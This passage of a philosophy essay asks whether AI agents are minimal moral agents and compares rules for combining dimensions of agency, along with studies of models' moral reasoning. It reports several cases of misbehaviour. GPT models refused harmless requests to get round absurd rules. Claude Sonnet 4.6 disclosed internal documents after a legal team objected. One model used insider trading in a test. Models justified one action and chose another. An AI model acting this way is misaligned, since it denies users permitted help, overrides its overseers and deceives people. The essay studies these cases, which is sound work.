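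But the coding agent also passes. It is missing acting for reasons and Bauby is missing efficacy, and the rule treats these gaps as equally serious. A defender needs to argue that only the number of missing dimensions matters, which is implausible because acting for reasons is much more closely tied to moral judgement than the other dimensions are.

The count also depends on how finely we divide the list. A cat that chose its actions by their expected value could earn three marks on Chai and Railton's list (for goal-directedness, expectation and decision-making) but only one on Dung's. Without a reason to prefer one list, the choice of k is arbitrary.

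### Gates and degrees

Doctors often combine a count with a requirement. To diagnose major depression, they look for at least five of nine symptoms, but one of the five has to be low mood or a loss of interest. A patient with insomnia, tiredness, poor concentration, weight loss and feelings of guilt has five symptoms but doesn't qualify for the diagnosis.

A mixed rule for moral agency has the same structure. A system passes if

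sᵢ ≥ mᵢ on every dimension that serves as a gate,

and its other scores are then matters of degree. Dung's two rules together form a mixed rule for agency in general, with minimal goal-directedness as the gate. For moral agency, suppose that acting for reasons is a second gate, with a minimum of moderate. The adult human and Bauby pass, and the chatbot, the coding agent and the cat fail.

Dimensions can also serve as requirements that a system must meet in order. *An Ordinal, Concept-driven Approach to Measurement* (2021) proposes a "lexical scale", which arranges the attributes of a concept as necessary and sufficient conditions for successive levels. A scale of moral agency built this way might require goals for the first level, beliefs for the second and reflection on reasons for the third. A system that could reflect but had no goals would not reach the first level.

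A gate only sets a minimum on one dimension. It doesn't determine how to rank two systems that both meet the minimum or both fall short of it. If acting for reasons instead had absolute priority, any difference on it would outweigh all differences on other dimensions, and the chatbot would rank above the cat.

The mixed rule needs an argument for each gate, as the conjunctive rule does for each condition, but it needs fewer arguments. It also needs an account of what the remaining scores measure. If they measured degrees of moral agency, Bauby would have become less of a moral agent when he had his stroke. It makes more sense to say that he could do less, for good or ill. Planning more plausibly affects the moral assessment, since we usually blame someone more for a planned killing than for one committed in a sudden rage. Even then, it seems to affect how much blame the killer deserves, not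 whether he is a moral agent.

There may be no exact point at which a system has enough capacity to act for reasons. D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue that words such as "healthy" are often vague both because the standard is unclear and because several ways of combining the dimensions are equally acceptable. "Moral agent" may be vague for both reasons. This vagueness isn't a good objection to requiring a minimum capacity to act for reasons. Nobody can name the day a child becomes a moral agent, but a newborn clearly isn't one and most adults clearly are.

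### The scrub jay

The choice of rule matters less than it seems once we add another animal, the western scrub jay. In an experiment that Raby and colleagues published in 2007, jays learned that they would get no breakfast in one of two compartments. When they could store food the evening before, they put more of it in that compartment. Suppose we give the jay the cat's scores for goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, a moderate score for planning, and a low one for acting for reasons. The table shows the results under the versions of the four rules used above, with every weight in the additive rule set to 1.

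| Rule | Chatbot | Coding agent | Cat | Scrub jay | Person with locked-in syndrome | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: total of at least 10 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conjunctive: moderate on all five | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Cluster: moderate on at least four | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mixed: moderate for acting for reasons | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

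Only the mixed rule gives the right answer for both animals and both humans. The jay scores at least as high as the coding agent on every dimension, and under all four rules a higher score never counts against a system. So whatever weights and minimums we choose, any of these rules that classifies the coding agent as a moral agent will also classify the jay as one.

This depends on the jay's score of "low" for acting for reasons, which may be too high. If the score should be zero, a gate set at "low" would admit the coding agent and exclude the jay. It would also admit the chatbot, unless autonomy or efficacy were also a gate.

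A better reply for a defender of the coding agent is that the list of dimensions is incomplete. Unlike a jay, the agent can explain why overcharging a customer would be wrong. Such explanations are weak evidence that it acts on moral reasons, but the ability to give them is a real difference, and none of the five dimensions measures it. If this ability matters to moral agency, the profile needs a dimension for it, because reweighting the existing five cannot capture the difference.

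## Do today's agents meet the conditions for minimal moral agency?

Dung's five dimensions of agency aren't enough to decide whether something is a moral agent. A scrub jay that raids another bird's store of nuts has done nothing wrong, however cleverly it planned the raid, and the dimensions don't capture what the jay lacks. Philosophers mostly argue about whether a moral agent must also respond to moral reasons, be able to answer for what it does, or be conscious. Some hold much less demanding views, under which existing machines are already moral agents.

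### The case that machines already qualify

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made the best-known case for counting artificial systems as moral agents in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They define an agent by three criteria, which Formosa and colleagues borrow for their account of basic agency. An interactive system affects its surroundings and responds to them. An autonomous system can change its own state without an outside trigger. An adaptable system can learn new rules of behaviour from experience. Floridi and Sanders hold that such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, even if it has no feelings or free will.

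A coding agent that runs in a loop, keeps notes on what worked and can delete a hospital's records meets all of these conditions. A search-and-rescue dog, one of Floridi and Sanders's examples, also meets them. They accept that the dog isn't responsible for saving a lost hiker, because the search is a game to the dog. They call it accountable instead, meaning that the good result came from it.

This distinction makes their view consistent but less relevant to minimal moral agency, which requires that we can judge the action right or wrong. We are glad the dog found the hiker, but we wouldn't think it had done wrong if it had chased a squirrel instead.

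Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe describe the wider dispute in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020). On the standard view, a moral agent needs certain inner states, and its behaviour is only evidence that it has them. On the functionalist view, it is enough to behave and react as a moral agent would. Behdadi and Munthe suggest setting this dispute aside and asking how far machines should take part in practices where we normally rely on moral agents, such as deciding which patient to treat first. An answer would help a hospital decide how to use a machine, but it wouldn't show whether the machine could do wrong.

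*Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (Tollon, 2019) defends a functionalist account and concludes that machines are moral agents or very soon will be. Tollon argues that we can't require inner states, because we can't observe them in other people either. He also denies that a being must be owed moral concern to be a moral agent. His argument about inner states is insufficient. We can't observe a colleague's intentions directly, but we still judge whether they tripped someone on purpose or by accident, and we blame them only if it was on purpose.

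In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) offers a better version of functionalism. He agrees that intentions are necessary and says a system has them when it has internal states that play the right role. Companies have intentions in this sense, and he thinks many artificial systems do too. But he also requires autonomy and an adequate response to moral reasons, and concluded that no machine yet had both.

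Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that a language model with memory, planning and the means to act has "functional free will", because it acts on intentions, has genuine alternatives and controls what it does. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two examples, an agent called Voyager that plays the video game Minecraft and an imagined military drone. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, similarly argues that we should judge whether a system has free will by whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses between alternatives, not by whether its algorithm is random or unpredictable.

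Voyager may well pass this test for free will. But choosing between mining iron and building a shelter involves no moral reasons, so Voyager needn't be able to recognise them to make that choice. Free will in this sense would give an agent the control that List's rule for responsibility requires, but no understanding of right and wrong.

### Recognising moral reasons

Semler lists four capacities that a moral agent needs: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. To have a moral concept, an agent must be able to apply it in varied and sophisticated ways, which plausibly includes distinguishing moral rules from conventions. An employee who thinks wearing the wrong tie is bad in the same way as stealing from the till doesn't understand what is wrong with stealing.

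In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar distinguishes two abilities that tests of "moral competence" often treat as one. Analytical competence is recognising and understanding reasons, and practical competence is being disposed to act on them. An ethics professor, for example, may understand moral reasons very well and still cheat on her taxes.

Language models do well on the analytical side. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), philosophers wrote marking schemes for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each scheme lists points a good analysis should cover, such as who might be harmed, and an automated judge checks whether a model's answer covers them. The best models covered only about 60% to 75% of the points, which looked disappointing.

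Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written marking schemes while the models had written essays, so they had models write marking schemes too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's schemes covered 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 71% for its essays. Points that only the models raised also outnumbered points that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one.

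Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. When language models rewrote those criteria to be more general, the average essay score rose from 71% to 89%. Some of this rise is unsurprising, since more general criteria are usually easier to satisfy.

One reason for caution about their results is that LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and fairly weak model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points when it wrote marking schemes, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either moral knowledge of this kind is easy to acquire from text, or the test can't distinguish good judgement from a long list of things that might matter, or both. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a marking scheme mainly shows what a model knows, and that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

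Written dilemmas also spare the model much of the task of working out what matters morally. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports that models generally beat untrained people on standard moral vignettes, but warns that such vignettes already pick out what is morally relevant. When the researchers buried the relevant facts in ordinary detail, the models did worse relative to people. That experiment used only 12 cases, and Lazar reports that his group has since repeated it with 1,000 and found that irrelevant detail no longer stopped models from finding what mattered. He considers this kind of sensitivity basically solved for text, unless the new test is too easy. Noticing what matters is harder when nobody has described the situation in writing, as when a nurse notices that a patient is afraid of her own son.

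Models are worse at recognising when a rule doesn't deserve respect. Lazar and his colleagues collected cases in which someone wanted help getting round an unjust or absurd rule and nobody would be hurt, along with control cases in which refusing was right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both. Grok helped with many requests of either kind, while Claude and Gemini distinguished better between them. Lazar attributes the failures to the companies' training rather than to limits on what the models can understand. The failures still matter for moral agency, because a system that treats every rule alike isn't responding to what makes some rules worth following.

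### Acting on moral reasons

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested practical competence by giving nine models decisions to carry out. In one scenario, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak and must either act immediately or obey an instruction to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent may recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has said she can't afford it. In the third, a customer of a financial company asks what data it keeps, and the agent can answer directly or send a link to the privacy policy, which is the preferred response under its instructions.

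Both options in each scenario are defensible, so Libert and colleagues marked neither as correct and instead tested whether each model decided coherently. They wrote five versions of every scenario with different wording but the same moral facts, and raised the stakes in five steps. They added cases in which everyone affected and everyone in authority wanted the same thing. Each model made 10,500 decisions.

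The models responded to what was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the costlier plan 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. But the models' choices also depended on wording. Rewording a scenario without changing the stakes changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of choosing an action by up to 99 percentage points. The largest such change was more than 50 points for eight of the nine models and 46 for the other.

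Libert and colleagues combine four scores into one:

coherence = (S × M × D × P)^¼

S is stability when the wording changes, M is whether the decisions move in one direction as the stakes rise, D is decisiveness, and P is success in the cases where everyone agrees. Negative values of P count as zero. Decisiveness is 0 if a model picks each option half the time and 1 if it always picks the same one. If any of the four is zero, the total is zero, as in a conjunctive rule. Otherwise, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 on the data-policy scenario even though its P was only 0.43. It favored openness so strongly that it insisted on giving customers details from internal documents after the legal team had said those documents contained errors.

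No model averaged more than 0.75 across the scenarios, and success in one didn't predict success in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in the chemical leak scenario but 0.21 in the data policy scenario. Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents aren't yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with anyone's values. That is a broad conclusion to draw from three scripted scenarios and nine models, none of which is among the strongest now available.

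The study also had no human comparison, and people are sensitive to wording too. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die under it. We don't conclude that those students were incapable of moral judgement. But the study's 99-point shift is about twice as large, and the rewording in the agents' scenarios was meant to be neutral, whereas Tversky and Kahneman chose theirs to bring out a known bias.

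Lazar's group found similar unevenness in models' stated values. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each describing more of some good or bad thing than the last, and had models compare every statement with 30 unrelated ones. A coherent judge should favour a statement more often as the good in it increases. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for keeping to that order, while a model without later training scored 10%.

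### Competence or imitation

A model could get a perfect score on these tests by imitating the moral arguments in its training text. Julia Haas and colleagues called this the "facsimile problem" in a 2026 *Nature* paper. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) summarises it, a language model's design doesn't guarantee that the process producing its moral answers resembles the reasoning those answers display. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's co-authors works, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. A hospital would need to know that the model will judge well in untested cases, and plausible advice in familiar cases doesn't show that.

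*Reasoning or Rhetoric? (2026)* found signs that 13 models imitate moral reasoning. It classified their explanations on a scale of moral development that runs from fear of punishment to universal principles. People seldom reach the top two stages, but the models overwhelmingly used the language of those stages, regardless of model size or dilemma. Some models also justified one action and chose another. The study proposes pairing dilemmas so that the nobler-sounding answer is sometimes wrong, which would show whether a model's answers follow from its argument or from a habit of sounding principled.

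An agent that learns moral language by imitation may still be morally competent. Children also learn it by copying adults, and a girl may say "that's not fair" for months before she sees that the rule also applies to her. Competence depends on whether the speaker comes to act on the words. The drop from 96% to 2% in the pension case is good evidence that a moral consideration can affect an AI agent's decision, though the effect of wording is good evidence that it doesn't do so reliably.

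### Answering for an action

When a man breaks a promise to a friend, she may resent it. Resenting it involves expecting him to recognize what he did, explain it and perhaps make it up to her. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that attitudes like resentment are central to holding people responsible. *Asymmetric Communication* describes a recent argument, based on Strawson and Hannah Arendt, that nobody can be the author of an act without being accountable for it, so language models can be neither authors nor accountable. Keshet similarly requires that an agent be able to answer for its commitments.

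Blame also matters to people because it can lose them friends, sleep or a job. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that people's moral decisions affect their own lives, while a "moral" language model's decisions wouldn't affect it in the same way. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a machine can't be responsible because it can't suffer, and so nobody can punish it. Raji and Bashir also cite a warning that rewards and penalties that work on human agents may not work on AI agents.

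Punishing an agent is even stranger when it can be copied. Suppose a company runs 500 copies of an agent and one of them forges a customer's signature. Ending that copy's session would hardly punish it, since the session would have ended that evening anyway. Deleting the model would also destroy the other 499 copies, which forged nothing. Retraining it would probably prevent more forgeries, but the retrained model wouldn't remember the original forgery. Floridi and Sanders list modifying, disconnecting and deleting a program as possible sanctions. These would protect customers, but they wouldn't hold the agent to account in Strawson's sense.

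Tollon replies that responsibility doesn't depend on whether anyone can punish the agent. This seems right. A man who poisons his business partner and dies of a heart attack an hour later escapes punishment, but he still did wrong. Memory loss doesn't remove responsibility either. A burglar who hits his head while running away and forgets the whole night still committed the burglary, though we may doubt whether to punish him. Copying or resetting a model affects how people can respond to a wrong, not whether the agent committed it.

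A more reasonable condition is that, when it acts, an agent can understand an objection and change course because of it. Current agents can do this to some extent. In the data-policy scenario, GPT-5.4 made the right choice every time when everyone agreed on what it was, but was erratic when it was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to give way in the same scenario. Agents can also explain themselves when asked, although they often leave out what influenced them.

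Agents are much worse at answering for an action later. A new session can read the log of the forgery and write a graceful apology, but it is like a new receptionist apologising for her predecessor's mistake. Further training could make the lesson last, but training can change an agent's conduct without the agent understanding the objection, as it can with a dog.

### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

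According to Formosa and colleagues, Himma states the standard view that a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and know basic moral requirements, and that both abilities depend on consciousness. An agent is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that agent, as there is something it is like to burn your hand.

In 2021, the philosopher Carissa Véliz called algorithms "moral zombies" because they may act like moral agents but feel nothing. She argues that one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. She also argues that a being without feelings can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. At most, it has a list of values with a number beside each.

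Véliz's point about pain is strong for cruelty but weaker for other wrongs. People born unable to feel physical pain can still know that it is wrong to break someone's arm. She could fairly reply that they have felt grief or shame and can reason from those feelings. But many acts are wrong for reasons other than the bad feelings they cause. A clerk who secretly throws away 50 votes wrongs the voters even if none of them finds out, and understanding why seems to require the idea of equality more than any memory of pain. Semler makes a similar point about concepts such as equality and democracy.

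Semler also answers the claim about valuing. In her example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. This counts as a desire because of what it makes her do, and it needn't feel like anything. Véliz might say that Thea wants the marker only for the sake of something she does care about, such as her students. Semler accepts that the chain of desires might end in a feeling, but she doubts that the feeling is what makes any of them a desire. An unconscious agent can value things if a desire is whatever guides an agent's choices in the right way, but not if every chain of desires must end in a feeling.

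Gudmunsen argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, because we are good at identifying moral agents even though we can't verify that anyone else is conscious. One objection is that people could identify gold long before they knew its atomic number, even though that number is what makes it gold. Gudmunsen therefore limits the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to judge. The objection still seems to apply, because moral agency could require consciousness even if consciousness is hard to check.

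No accepted test shows whether a language model is conscious, and what a model writes about its own feelings is weak evidence. So if moral agency requires consciousness, we can't say that current agents are moral agents. But the arguments for that requirement are too weak to settle the question alone.

### Comparing agents with children

Young children are a good test of these conditions because they gain minimal moral agency well before they deserve full blame. Semler thinks toddlers don't yet have it, but a seven-year-old who hides her brother's hamster to make him cry has clearly done something wrong.

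Children acquire moral concepts quite early. The psychologist Judith Smetana found in 1981 that preschoolers tend to think hitting is wrong even where no rule forbids it, but that breaking other rules matters less where those rules don't apply. Semler has in mind this distinction between morals and conventions, which some models failed to make when users asked for help with unjust rules.

| Ability | Two-year-old | Seven-year-old | Best AI agents of 2026 |
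|---|---|---|---|
| explaining why an act is wrong | hardly at all | in simple terms | often better than an untrained adult, for written cases |
| judging alike when only the wording changes | poor | uneven | uneven |
| holding back from what it sees is wrong | rarely | often | sometimes |
| learning from a reprimand for next time | a little | yes | only through saved notes or further training |
| feeling guilt or sympathy | some sympathy | yes | unknown |

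Comparison with children shows that some conditions are too strict for minimal moral agency. Consistent judgement can't be necessary, because a seven-year-old may change her mind just because an adult asks again. A fully examined set of values can't be necessary either, and neither can being a fit target for legal punishment. But Floridi and Sanders's criteria are too lenient, since a two-year-old meets them easily.

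Current agents reason about morality at least as well as a seven-year-old, but her understanding influences her behaviour more consistently than theirs does. If her mother explains on Monday why hiding the hamster was cruel, she may leave it alone on Tuesday when nobody is watching, and she may also stop hiding her friend's shoes. She will often fail, but over months her parents can see the lesson change how she behaves. Researchers have little evidence of this kind for AI agents. Models refuse many harmful requests, but they were trained specifically to refuse them, and the agents involved in the July 2026 attack rarely stopped when they recognised that it was wrong.

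### The verdict under each set of conditions

| Conditions | Do the best current agents meet them? |
|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders: interactive, autonomous, adaptable and able to cause good or harm | yes, if they run in a loop and keep notes |
| Martela: intentions, alternatives and control | probably, but these are conditions for free will, not moral agency |
| Semler: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding | partly; the weakest point is acting on moral reasons reliably |
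| Gudmunsen: intentions, responsiveness to moral reasons and autonomy | no, mainly because they lack autonomy |
| Strawson's followers: able to take part in blame, apology and repair | only within a session |
| Himma: deliberation and moral knowledge, both through consciousness | no, unless they are conscious |

Gudmunsen denies that designed systems are autonomous because they generally get their moral judgements from their designers. But this rules out autonomy only if a machine can't later question what it was taught, just as a person can question values learned from parents. There is still little evidence that current agents can do this questioning and act on the result.

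Semler's conditions fit the minimal status best, because a seven-year-old meets them and a toddler doesn't. Researchers can also collect the evidence needed to judge whether an agent meets them. If moral responsiveness is a gate, as acting for reasons was under the mixed rule, current agents come closer to passing it than the jay or the cat, since moral considerations change some of their decisions. But to meet the standard we apply to a child, this must happen fairly regularly and for reasons the agent can maintain, and no study has yet shown that.

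### What would change for developers and users

If an AI agent were a minimal moral agent, its developer might hope to share the blame with it for harm it causes, and there is some basis for this. A shop that sells a kitchen knife isn't normally responsible when the buyer stabs someone, because the buyer chose to do it. Tollon expects cases in which no human is responsible for a harm but a machine may be.

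The comparison with children suggests the opposite. If a father leaves a loaded gun on the kitchen table and his eight-year-old son shoots a neighbour, the boy may have known it was wrong, but that hardly reduces the father's responsibility. The father is responsible because he knew the boy's judgement was poor. A minimal moral agent is by definition one whose judgement we can't fully rely on, so people who give it power bear more responsibility than they would if they gave the same power to a competent adult.

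Developers and users also control things that no parent does. Libert and colleagues ran an older test that gives an AI trader an incentive to use inside information. They varied only the temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5% of runs at the lowest setting and 53% at a moderate one. If a bank chose the moderate setting without testing it, the bank would be responsible for much of the resulting crime, whether or not we count the agent as a moral agent.

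Responsibility still has to fall on the right people. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems (2025)* favours placing liability on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. This will often be the provider, because a user may be unable to find the fault. A woman who asks an agent to renew her insurance can't inspect its training, though she would share the blame if she had told it to lie about her health. The victim also needs compensation, which an agent without money of its own can't pay.

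Some decisions may have to stay with people even if machines become moral agents. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) argues that an unconscious moral agent would differ from a human one in its feelings and in what others owe it, and that this matters where relationships and responsibility are at stake. A doctor who decides to stop a patient's treatment can sit with the family afterwards, and she may still be troubled by the decision years later. An unconscious agent might reach the same decision for equally good reasons, but the family couldn't expect it to feel regret.
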